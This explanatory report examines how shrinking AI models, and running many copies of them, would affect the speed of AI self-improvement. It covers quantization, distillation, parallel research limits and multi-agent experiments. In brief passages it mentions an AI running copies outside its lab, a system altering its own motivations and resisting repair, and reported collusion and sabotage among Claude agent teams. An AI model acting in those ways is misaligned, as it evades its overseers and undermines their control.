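Quantization means rounding each weight to one of a small set of values. An 8-bit weight can take 256 values, a 4-bit weight 16, and a 2-bit weight four. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained models and measured the models' knowledge again. At 8 bits the models lost nothing, but at 4 bits the knowledge they could store fell from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7.

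The table applies this to the hypothetical model, using the chips from the previous section, which each have 384 gigabytes of fast memory. It treats the model as storing facts just as well as an ordinary model of the same total size.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Chips to hold them | Memory left on 27 chips | Speed limit for one stream on 27 chips | Capacity for facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
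| 8 | 10 terabytes | 27 | 0.4 terabytes | 700 tokens a second | 20 trillion bits |
| 4 | 5 terabytes | 14 | 5.4 terabytes | 1,400 tokens a second | 7 trillion bits |
| 2 | 2.5 terabytes | 7 | 7.9 terabytes | 2,800 tokens a second | not measured |

Reducing precision from 8 bits to 4 bits halves the size of the weights, but it leaves nearly 15 times as much memory on the same 27 chips for the caches of running copies. It also loses a lot of knowledge. The 4-bit model needs 5 terabytes to hold 7 trillion bits of facts. An 8-bit model with 3.5 trillion parameters could hold as many in 3.5 terabytes, so it would be the better choice if facts were all that mattered.

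Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one way of rounding, applied after training. A lab can instead imitate the rounding during training, so that the model learns weights that tolerate it. Allen-Zhu and Li also filled their models close to capacity, and a model with spare capacity would lose less from rounding. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a leading open model, works well at about 4.5 bits per parameter.

The limit is firmer at 2 bits per weight, because a weight with four possible values can hold at most 2 bits of information of any kind. To keep 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, a model would have to use every weight perfectly, leaving no room for grammar or reasoning. A model already filled to capacity must therefore lose some knowledge or ability at this precision.

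These losses can be hard to notice. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small models with heavily rounded weights still write rare words that they can no longer define. Rare words appear less often in training, so a model probably stores them with less redundancy. A lab that tested only the compressed model's fluency would miss the damage.

### Training a small model on a large one

Distillation is another way to make a model smaller. A lab runs a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller one, the student, to reproduce its answers or the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. The probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, because they show which wrong answers were nearly right. The student can learn a method of solving problems without discovering it by trial and error.

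A distilled student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters can still store only about a tenth as many facts. It can also inherit the teacher's mistakes. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong. For models from different companies, the typical rate of identical wrong answers was zero. But Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as each of four models from other companies 36% to 50% of the time, which Li considers consistent with heavy training on other models' outputs. If a self-improvement loop trained each new model on its predecessor's text, such errors could last for many rounds unless the lab checked the text against something else.

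### Fewer weights for the same score

Better architectures, data and training have greatly reduced the model size needed for a given score. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this with "capability density", which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's performance, divided by the given model's actual parameter count. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs like a 40-billion-parameter reference model has a density of four.

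The 2024 paper found that density was doubling about every three months. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for the best open models released between February 2023 and April 2025. At that rate, the size needed for a fixed score falls almost 11-fold in a year. Matching the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 930 billion parameters after one year and 86 billion after two.

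A doubling every 3.5 months is probably too optimistic as a guide to general ability. Li illustrates the trend with a 2026 model with 7 billion parameters that matches a 2023 model with 70 billion. That is a tenfold reduction in about three years, whereas that doubling rate would give more than a thousandfold reduction. The result depends heavily on which models and tests one compares, and developers may also train models to do well on popular tests.

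Li then compared models of the same size released at different times and found that newer small models reason better than older ones but recall about as many facts. Scores rose by about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and by 0.8 points a month on MMLU-Pro, a broader test. On SimpleQA, which tests factual recall, they rose by only 0.03 points a month. On Li's own factual questions, the trend across 100 models was 0.13 points a month, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The density trend would have predicted 1.29.

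This mostly helps an AI researcher, because models that can reason, write code and follow instructions have been getting smaller, and facts can stay on a disk until a model looks them up. Li cites earlier work in which models failed to recall obscure facts but succeeded when they could retrieve them. Looking things up still takes time and fills the cache with text, and a researcher that has never come across an idea may not think to search for it.

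*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to run open-weight models at a fixed ability to about a third each year. Prices for running models have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year depending on the study, partly because of price competition and better hardware. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would get only the software gains.

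### Where shrinking fails

New abilities may require large models even if today's abilities come to fit in smaller ones. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems might need much more computing power, and that a large share of useful work might require such systems. A self-improving lab would want its best model for the hardest research problems, even if last year's abilities now fit on a single chip. It could give routine work to a small model and save the large one for choosing ideas and interpreting results.

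Rounding the weights of a finished model also doesn't reduce the resources needed to train it. The hypothetical model can run on 14 chips with its weights rounded to 4 bits, but training it by the usual method still takes 160 terabytes of memory. If the lab can train a model with fewer parameters from the start, it needs less memory for both training and running the model.

Shrinking the weights also helps less and less, because the caches of running copies do not shrink with them. At 2 bits, the weights would take up less than a quarter of the memory on 27 chips, and the remaining 7.9 terabytes would hold about 980 compressed caches of 8 gigabytes each. Even if the weights took up no space, only about a third more caches would fit. To fit more copies than that, the lab would have to shrink the caches or get more chips.

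## What copying contributes, and what limits it

Shrinking a model makes room for more copies, but more copies speed up self-improvement only if they can find different useful things to do.

### The cost of making a copy

The hypothetical model's 10 terabytes of weights are 80,000 gigabits, so a data-center link that carries 400 gigabits a second can transfer the whole model in 200 seconds. If training took three months, it took nearly 39,000 times as long as the transfer. A lab can copy the weights to many groups of chips by having each machine that receives them pass them on. The number of machines with the weights then doubles every 200 seconds, so a thousand groups have them within about 33 minutes.

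*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares producing people with copying digital minds, meaning any minds that run on computers. A person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and raising a child for the first 18 years cost more than $200,000 in the United States. A digital mind can be copied far faster, and copying it costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

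A lab can copy a model's memory state as well as its weights. Genewein and colleagues list "lossless replication" among the advantages of digital intelligence that grow with computing power, and they include a system's memory state as well as its code. For a language model, the memory state is mostly the text it is working on and the KV cache computed from that text. With a million tokens in context, a compressed cache would be 8 gigabytes and cross the same link in about a sixth of a second, while the more common kind would be 410 gigabytes and take about eight seconds. The lab could also send only the text, about 3 megabytes, and have the receiving chips recompute the cache. Either way, the new copy starts from where the original was, with no training or briefing.

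A copy of a model needs chips to run. A lab can easily keep a thousand sets of weights on disk, but loading them all into fast memory at once would take 27,000 chips. Sotala concludes that the number of digital minds would depend mainly on the available hardware, much as human populations depend on food and medicine. A system might run copies on machines outside the lab, legally or illegally, but those copies would need memory and computing power too.

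Sotala also discusses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that owners would keep making copies until a copy earned no more than its hardware cost. A lab that wanted the fastest progress would stop copying when the chips for another copy would contribute more to some other use, such as experiments. How soon it reaches that point depends on how much each additional copy contributes.

### Testing changes and going back

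Copies make it safer to experiment on an AI system. A lab can change one copy, test it and compare it with the unchanged original. If the change does harm, the lab deletes the modified copy and goes back to the original. Sotala imagines a digital mind creating thousands or even millions of modified copies, testing each over a long period and deleting those whose changes were harmful or made no difference.

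Restoring a saved version helps only if the tests catch the damage. Sotala warns that some changes could cause long-term problems that nobody notices at first. A system might also change its own motivations so that it only believes it is achieving its goals, and might then not want to repair the fault. The decision to restore the saved version should therefore not depend on the modified copy's judgment.

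Labs can also return an agent to an earlier memory state. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, and its session is the growing record of that work. Long sessions can become less productive. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team of communicating agents that kept their sessions for 30 more proposals each improved its result by only 1.4%. On one task, a team that both communicated and periodically discarded its sessions ended 15% ahead of parallel agents that did neither. Communication probably explains much of that lead, since the team was already 13% ahead before it first discarded its sessions.

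### Specialists and shared learning

Copies of the same model can do different jobs. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organization. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst. All of them run on the same weights and differ only in the text they are given, which includes a role description, and in the work they have done since. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read another's full record of work.

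Specialists of this kind need little extra hardware because they can share one stored set of weights. A lab could also train a separate model for each specialty. Genewein and colleagues suggest training a specialist on many lifetimes' worth of simulated or replayed experience, then launching many copies when there is demand and halting them afterwards. But each specialty with its own full set of weights needs another 10 terabytes of fast memory. The lab can reduce this amount by storing only small differences from a common set.

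Copies can also learn from one another, most simply in writing. If one copy finds that a certain change makes training unstable, it can write a note that thousands of others can read at once. Copies with the same weights can also share what Genewein and colleagues call "raw learning signal, such as averaged gradient updates". The lab averages the adjustments computed from each copy's experience and applies the result to the weights they all use. For the hypothetical model, one full gradient at two bytes per weight is 20 terabytes and takes 400 seconds to cross the link, whereas a note takes almost no time. But a change to the weights lasts, while a note helps a copy only when it is in that copy's context.

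Shared experience is not always enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching another agent may not provide all the information needed to learn how to make decisions. For example, the record might show which experiment an AI researcher chose but not what information it had at the time.

### Duplicated work

If a company builds a second factory identical to its first, it can produce at least twice as much. But a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the discovery. Trammell starts from this difference to ask how much a large population of AI researchers would speed up research.

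Economic models of research often represent duplication with an exponent, λ (lambda):

effective research effort = (number of researchers)^λ

If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, other things being equal. If λ is 0, additional researchers contribute nothing. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers provide √10 (about 3.2) times the effective effort, and getting ten times the effort takes a hundred times as many researchers.

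| Increase in researchers | Gain at λ = 0.75 | Gain at λ = 0.5 | Gain at λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 32 times | 5.6 times |
| 1 million times | 32,000 times | 1,000 times | 32 times |

At λ = 0.5, a lab that halves the size of its model and so doubles its number of copies gets only 41% more effective effort. Making each copy faster is better than adding copies, because it doesn't increase duplication. A hundred copies at the original speed do as much thinking in a month as ten copies at ten times the speed, but they are more likely to repeat one another's work. On a fixed set of chips, a lab often has to choose between more copies and faster ones.

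Copies duplicate work when they choose ideas without coordinating. Suppose there are 1,000 equally promising ideas, and each copy picks one at random without telling the others. A hundred copies would try about 95 different ideas on average, and a thousand copies would try about 632. Ten thousand copies would almost certainly try all 1,000, but that is only 1.6 times as many as a thousand copies would try. A shared list of claimed ideas would let a thousand copies cover everything, so better coordination can raise λ, but the other nine thousand copies would still have nothing new to try.

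### Shared mistakes

Copies of one model have learned the same things, so they tend to find the same ideas promising and overlook the same alternatives. The program that generates text chooses each token partly by chance, which makes copies diverge even when they start with the same context. But if the weights make a good idea look hopeless, nearly every copy will fail to pursue it.

Trammell calls this lack of diversity "a severe limitation" of today's systems. Even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell offers this as a judgment and does not measure how strongly the copies' biases are correlated.

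The correlation between copies' errors matters a great deal when they check each other's work. Suppose each of 11 copies misjudges a result 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, and the other ten copies would add no accuracy. Real copies probably fall between these two cases. Zarov and colleagues found that the share of runs in which their agents reviewed one another's work rose from 40% to 67% during training. Such reviews can catch mistakes in carrying out a plan, but they are less likely to catch a false belief that both agents share.

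Labs have some ways around the problem that copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. They can mix in models trained by other companies, since models from different companies rarely gave the same wrong answers to obscure questions in Li's tests. They can also give copies different instructions or further training, and check claims by experiment, which can reveal errors that all the copies share. Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more diverse than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

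### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't be split among copies because its steps must be done in order. Each step of training, for example, starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Research has a similar order on a larger scale. If an idea needs ten week-long trial runs, and the design of each run depends on the previous result, the project takes ten weeks no matter how many copies work on it.

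Sotala uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, to show how much this matters. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among n processors and the rest cannot, the job speeds up by:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

When 90% of a job can be divided among processors, ten processors make it 5.3 times as fast and a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast. No number of processors can make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before.

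Sotala also gives the usual reply, from the computer scientist John Gustafson, that people with more processors often tackle larger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. A lab with a thousand times as many copies and chips could test a thousand variations in each of the ten weeks and carry the best one forward. It would probably get a better result, but it would still have to wait the ten weeks. To shorten the wait, the lab would need faster chips, or experiments that give useful answers in fewer steps.

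### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

In a model with a fixed λ above zero, a lab can speed up research without limit by adding researchers. Trammell considers this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling to the model, set by "parallelization technology", which is whatever lets researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Effective research inputs equal the raw inputs or the amount this technology can handle, whichever is smaller. If a lab has a million AI researchers but its tools can keep only 50,000 usefully busy, the other 950,000 add nothing until the tools improve. With no ceiling and λ = 0.5, going from 50,000 researchers to a million would make research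 about 4.5 times as fast.

Whether an intelligence explosion follows then depends on how fast the ceiling rises, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as effective research inputs, it makes no difference, and the usual models' predictions stand.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
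- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may make progress faster, but progress does not keep accelerating.

This weakens a common argument for an intelligence explosion. Economists compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown, and conclude that a feedback loop would accelerate if algorithms improved faster. Trammell accepts that a loop on fixed inputs would fail if algorithms had improved more slowly. But faster improvement is no longer enough to predict an explosion, because the past record doesn't show whether tools for coordination could keep up with a sudden, large increase in AI researchers.

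The model doesn't show that the ceiling is low. Trammell thinks the ceiling has rarely been the main obstacle, and that replacing people with AI researchers could raise it sharply, because copies don't need years of education and can share code and records directly. AI researchers could also work on raising it. And automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for example by producing AI researchers with better judgment about which experiments to run.

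Copies would not automatically cooperate well. Sotala notes that people in large groups tend to leave the work to others, and suggests that copies with a shared goal could avoid this. But Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The agents worked together efficiently when one could use another like a tool, giving it a clear request and getting back a result. They did worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

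### What happens when labs add agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Several studies from 2026 ran similar tests, though mostly on software rather than AI research.

*Agensh* (2026) tested the largest range of agent numbers. The agents all used the same model and had six hours to reproduce existing software. On pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added an average of about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points beyond that. Some of this decline may be because the remaining tests were harder, which would slow down any number of agents.

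Measuring the time needed to reach a fixed score avoids part of that problem. On pandoc, 8 agents first passed 30% of the tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. If 16 times as many agents were three times as fast, λ would be about 0.4. This estimate is rough because each group could have reached 30% at any time since the previous check, and one program is weak evidence about research in general.

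Proofs that a computer can check are unusually well suited to many copies of an agent, because the copies can prove separate parts and know at once whether each part is right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days with 29,500 intermediate theorems. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents later produced a proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, and wrote only a third as many tokens. But they ran a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof, so the larger team doesn't account for all of the improvement.

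The two projects also give examples of parallelization technology. Early attempts at the first proof failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. A platform fixed this by recording which statements still needed proof and how they depended on each other. The later team used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. Hardware was also a constraint. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so Martin and colleagues gave every agent its own virtual machine.

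A team also uses more computing power than one agent, so a fair comparison has to give the single agent the same amount, as Zarov and colleagues did. On difficult mathematical proofs, a chief executive agent with eight specialists scored 39.0%, compared with 23.8% for one agent. But across their benchmarks, one agent that could write as many tokens as the whole team achieved about four-fifths of the team's overall gain. The team's main advantage was speed. The researchers calculated that it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. Teamwork did not help on coding. Two models not trained for teamwork did worse in the same organization than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, so teamwork seems to be a skill that models have to learn.

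Spending more on a team of agents does not always improve the results. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building apps, using two models at two levels of effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, and only one of the four comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that, at a fixed budget, many small teams did better than one big team when the best team's answer counted. Agents in small teams still get some of the benefits of communication, while other teams are free to try different approaches.

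Better coordination can postpone the diminishing returns. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), agents resolved conflicting changes to a program as they arose, rather than at the end. When the limit was raised from two agents to four and then eight, the number of software projects they completed rose from 7 to 8 and then 10, out of 16. The cost rose from $199 to $429, but each percentage point of score still cost $5 to $6.

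There is less evidence from AI research itself, and it is less encouraging. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* compared four parallel agents with one. The four did 21% better on an optimization problem from a programming contest, but no better on nanochat-autoresearch, where agents try to improve the training of a small language model. This is close to the experiment Trammell proposed, although four agents are far too few to show where a ceiling might be. *AIRA_2* (2026) fits a formula for how scores rise with the number of research agents and their running time. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns to both, so the fit is weak evidence that returns diminish at the rate it predicts.

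How agents share their findings also matters. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested agents that optimize GPU kernels, the small programs that run directly on AI chips. When agents shared experience and had specialized roles, their kernels ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than when agents explored independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than with sharing alone. These ranges imply that sharing alone did worse than not sharing in at least one of the seven comparisons, possibly because agents that read about an early success all pursued the same idea.

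More copies also can't supply an ability the model lacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model is far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speedup covers all causes, not only AI.

AI research agents can also have more ideas than they have the computing power to test. *AutoScientists* (2026) compared crews of 2, 4, 9 and 14 agents on three tasks, including training a small language model, and found that larger crews should be faster at similar quality. The researchers lacked the resources to run the agents in parallel, so they ran them one after another, and their speed estimates rest partly on calculation. They recommend using only as many agents as are needed to keep the available experimental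 compute in use, and adding agents that analyze results only when the experiments start to cluster around a few similar ideas.

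## How many copies a supercomputer can run

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the lab can use the same machine to run many copies of the new model at once. If that model is the first one able to do AI research, the lab can put all of those copies to work on research without buying more chips.

### From training to running

A common rule of thumb gives the size of that staff. Let N be the number of active weights and D the number of training tokens. To produce a token, the chips multiply each active weight by a number and add the result to a running total, which takes about 2N operations. Training on a token starts with the same calculation. The chips then work backward through the network to compute each weight's gradient, which takes about 4N more. So:

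training = 6ND operations

running = 2N operations per token

tokens the training operations could have generated = 6ND / 2N = 3D

If the machine used its arithmetic circuits as efficiently to run the model as to train it, it could generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on in the time that training took. The model's size doesn't affect this ratio, because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. In later stages of training, the model writes the text it learns from, which adds another 2N operations per token and raises the ratio from three to four. The rule ignores the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, which can be substantial in long texts.

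Suppose the hypothetical model from the earlier sections, with 500 billion active weights, was trained on 100 trillion tokens in 90 days. These figures are illustrative, though 100 trillion tokens is only about three times what DeepSeek used for its larger V4 model. The training would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, is xAI's run for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

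In the next 90 days, the same machine could generate 300 trillion tokens, or about 39 million a second. That is enough for about 770,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The real number would be lower, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they used their arithmetic circuits a fifth as efficiently as in training, the machine would run about 150,000 copies.

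### Whether the copies fit in memory

The copies also have to fit in fast memory. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in training, the training run needs about 39,000 chips. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a forecasting project, uses peak speeds of 1 to 6 × 10¹⁵ for recent and upcoming chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of fast memory, half as much as the chips in the earlier sections, the machine has about 7.5 petabytes.

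Half of that memory could hold about 370 complete sets of weights. The other half could hold the working memory for about 370,000 copies, if each copy needs 10 gigabytes, a little more than a compressed key-value cache takes up.

| Limit on the example machine | Copies |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, used as well as in training | 770,000 |
| Memory, at 10 gigabytes per copy | 370,000 |
| Arithmetic, used a fifth as well as in training | 150,000 |
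| Memory, at 410 gigabytes per copy | 9,000 |

The last row assumes the common, uncompressed type of cache, holding a million tokens. With caches that large, memory would be by far the tightest limit. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reports that long agent sessions already strain fast memory, and operators move some of the caches to slower memory or disks.

"A fifth" is a reasonable guess given the memory bandwidth. With 150,000 copies running, weights and caches fill about 70% of the memory, and the chips may have to read nearly all of that data for every new token. Reading it from the HBM4 memory described earlier would take about 21 milliseconds, which allows just under 50 tokens a second per copy. More copies would fit in memory, but every copy would then write more slowly.

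### How the estimate compares with real chips

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without falling below a set speed. According to Nvidia, the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger V4 model, with speed targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that one Nvidia GB300 chip served 57.5 agents, while the older H200 served 1.4.

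These results allow a check on the rule of thumb. Training V4 Pro on its 33 trillion tokens in 90 days would take about 1,250 chips like those in the example. By the 3D rule, those chips could run 255,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, but at 57.5 agents per chip they would run 72,000. If the agents wrote nonstop at 20 tokens a second, each chip would generate text at 11% of the rate that training's efficiency would allow, and at 60 tokens a second it would reach 34%. The assumed fifth falls between these two figures. The comparison is rough because real agents also read long documents and wait for their tools.

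The benchmark also shows how poorly operations per second predict the number of copies. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents as the H200, although it is only about two and a half times as fast at the kind of arithmetic common in training. Nvidia reports that a GB300 system produces up to 15 times as much text per megawatt as an H200 system when both run DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much when both run the larger Kimi K3. One likely reason for the larger gain with Kimi K3 is that its 1.56 terabytes of weights don't fit in the fast memory of a single eight-chip H200 server.

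### Published estimates

Eth and Davidson reached a similar number in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that a machine able to train a leading model of early 2025 could then run "probably hundreds of thousands of copies", each producing about ten words a second. At that slower speed, about 13 tokens a second, the example machine would run about 600,000 copies, even if it used only a fifth as much of its arithmetic capacity as in training.

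They also expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. Under the 3D rule, if the speed per copy and the length of training stay the same, the number of copies grows only as fast as the number of training tokens. A tenfold increase needs ten times as many tokens, more training per token, or better ways of running the finished model. Training a larger model on the same number of tokens would not allow more copies, because each copy would need more computing power to run.

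The more serious uncertainty is how much work each copy does. Forethought warns that the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. In that case, 10 million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. If each copy on the example machine needed 1,000 seconds to do what an expert does in one, its 150,000 copies would do the work of 150 experts, which could be no more than a lab's human staff already does. The work would also be slow unless the system could split its thinking into parts that run at the same time.

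In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. High-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so they used projected shipments of it from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents per chip. With the most capable models, agents running day and night would supply as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 168 hours, about 4.2 times a 40-hour working week, so roughly 33 million to 170 million agents would be running at once.

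For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the central estimate is 1.9 billion agents, 11 to 57 times as many as for a top model. Dividing the AgentPerf result of 57.5 agents per chip by that ratio gives about one to five per chip for a top model. The example machine's 150,000 copies come to about four per chip, near the upper end of that range. At one per chip, it would run only 39,000. This is only a rough check, because part of Li and Bye's range may come from uncertainty about the number of chips.

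Li and Bye counted working hours without adjusting for the quality of the work. They also counted every chip, whoever owns it. A single lab would control only some of them, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading model developers.

### The largest data centers

The example machine is small compared with the largest sites now running. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the New Carlisle site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. xAI's Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

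Power measures how much hardware a site can run, but not directly how many copies. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, compared with about 98,000 for the example machine. If the number of copies grew in proportion to arithmetic speed, New Carlisle could run about 1.1 million copies of the hypothetical model. It could run many more copies of a smaller model. A site with the same arithmetic speed built from GB300s would have around 280,000 chips, and at 57.5 agents per chip it could run 16 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

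These figures assume that a site does nothing else. Epoch AI points out that a data center can run many jobs at once or serve several users, so its full capacity may not be available to one training run or one group of AI researchers.

The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), which combines chip sales with an index of how well each type of chip runs models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that chips can improve much more at running models than they do in operations per second, as the comparison between the GB300 and the H200 also showed. A lab that replaces its old chips can therefore increase the number of copies it runs by more than it increases its computing capacity.

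### Comparing a machine with brains

Another way to guess how many human-level researchers a machine could run is to divide its computing power by the brain's. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections passes on one to ten signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. If each connection did one operation every millisecond, the figure would be 10¹⁷.

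At its peak speed, the example machine does about 10²⁰ operations a second, which would match a million brains at the lowest of these figures, 100,000 at 10¹⁵ and 1,000 at the highest.

The thousandfold range is only part of the problem, because nobody knows how much of a neuron's activity a program would have to reproduce to think as well as a person. Matching one signal might take many operations, or a program might get the same result with far fewer. Brains store memories in the same connections that do the processing, whereas a chip has to fetch its weights from memory. The brain figures therefore leave out the limit on memory bandwidth that keeps a chip's arithmetic circuits idle.

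One copy of the hypothetical model, writing 50 tokens a second, uses 5 × 10¹³ operations a second. This is a twentieth of the middle brain estimate, but the ratio is a poor guide to how capable the model is compared with a person. Current models, for example, write code far faster than any programmer but still do badly at choosing research problems. The number of copies therefore has to be calculated from the computing power an actual model needs, and their value has to be judged by testing what they can do.

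### The hardware overhang

Predictions about AI used to rely more on comparisons with the brain. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument made by several AI researchers. These researchers expected hardware to pass the brain's processing power within a few decades and human-level software to follow within about two decades, so they concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. Critics usually disputed the second step, because having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to program a mind.

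Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the critics were right and software took much longer. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so when someone wrote the program, the available machines would be much larger than it needed, a surplus called a hardware overhang. Sandberg summarized the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

If hardware keeps improving, the number of copies a project can run grows the longer the software takes to write. Suppose the largest machine a project can afford doubles in computing power every two years, and a human-level AI always needs the same amount. If someone writes the program as soon as the machine can run it, the project can run one copy. If the program takes ten more years, the project can run 32 copies, and after twenty years it can run 1,024.

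An early AI would therefore start slowly, because its numbers could grow only as fast as hardware did, whereas a late one could multiply within days. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that is both late and smooth. He considered the late, sudden kind more dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and there would be little time to make the AI safe.

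Sandberg's reason for thinking software might arrive late may also weaken the case for a sudden explosion. He thought progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must follow one another, so 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten. If that is true of people, it may also be true of AIs doing research, and the thousand copies that an overhang makes possible would help much less than their number suggests. A sudden explosion would then require either that improving the first AI be easier to divide among many researchers than inventing it was, or that the copies also think faster.

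Hardware and software have also turned out to be less separate than the argument implies. Sandberg recognized that better hardware had improved AI in areas such as chess and computer vision, but he judged that software had often produced the bigger jumps. Modern language models depend on training runs that nobody could have afforded in 2010. Cheaper computing power helped produce this software, so human-level AI is less likely to arrive decades after the hardware for it.

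But the need for training creates its own overhang. In the 2010 argument, an AI needs a single amount of computing power, so a project with barely enough has none to spare. A neural network needs much more computing power to train than to run. A lab with barely enough to train the first AI researcher may still be able to run 150,000 copies the day after training ends. So even if an AI is built as soon as hardware allows, there can be a surplus of computing power, provided that each copy needs little enough to run.

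### When the first system needs the whole machine

Each copy might be expensive to run. In Sandberg's early case, researchers build the first AI at the limit of what they can afford, so it occupies nearly the whole machine. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, by the AI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (online 2011, book chapter 2012), considers the same possibility. They saw copying as one of the main mechanisms of an intelligence explosion, because a system that became a world expert could be copied to make a whole team of experts. If the first such system needed a world-class supercomputer, a massive effort might produce hundreds of those machines, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

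Loosemore and Goertzel still thought that hardware would slow only the early stages. As computing power got cheaper, more copies could run, and they would help design better AI and hardware. Loosemore and Goertzel suggested that an AI on an expensive, unusual supercomputer might take five years to double its intelligence, while one on ordinary hardware might take two months. They counted even a slow rise to 1,000 times human ability as an explosion of sorts, so by their definition hardware affects how fast an explosion happens more than whether it happens.

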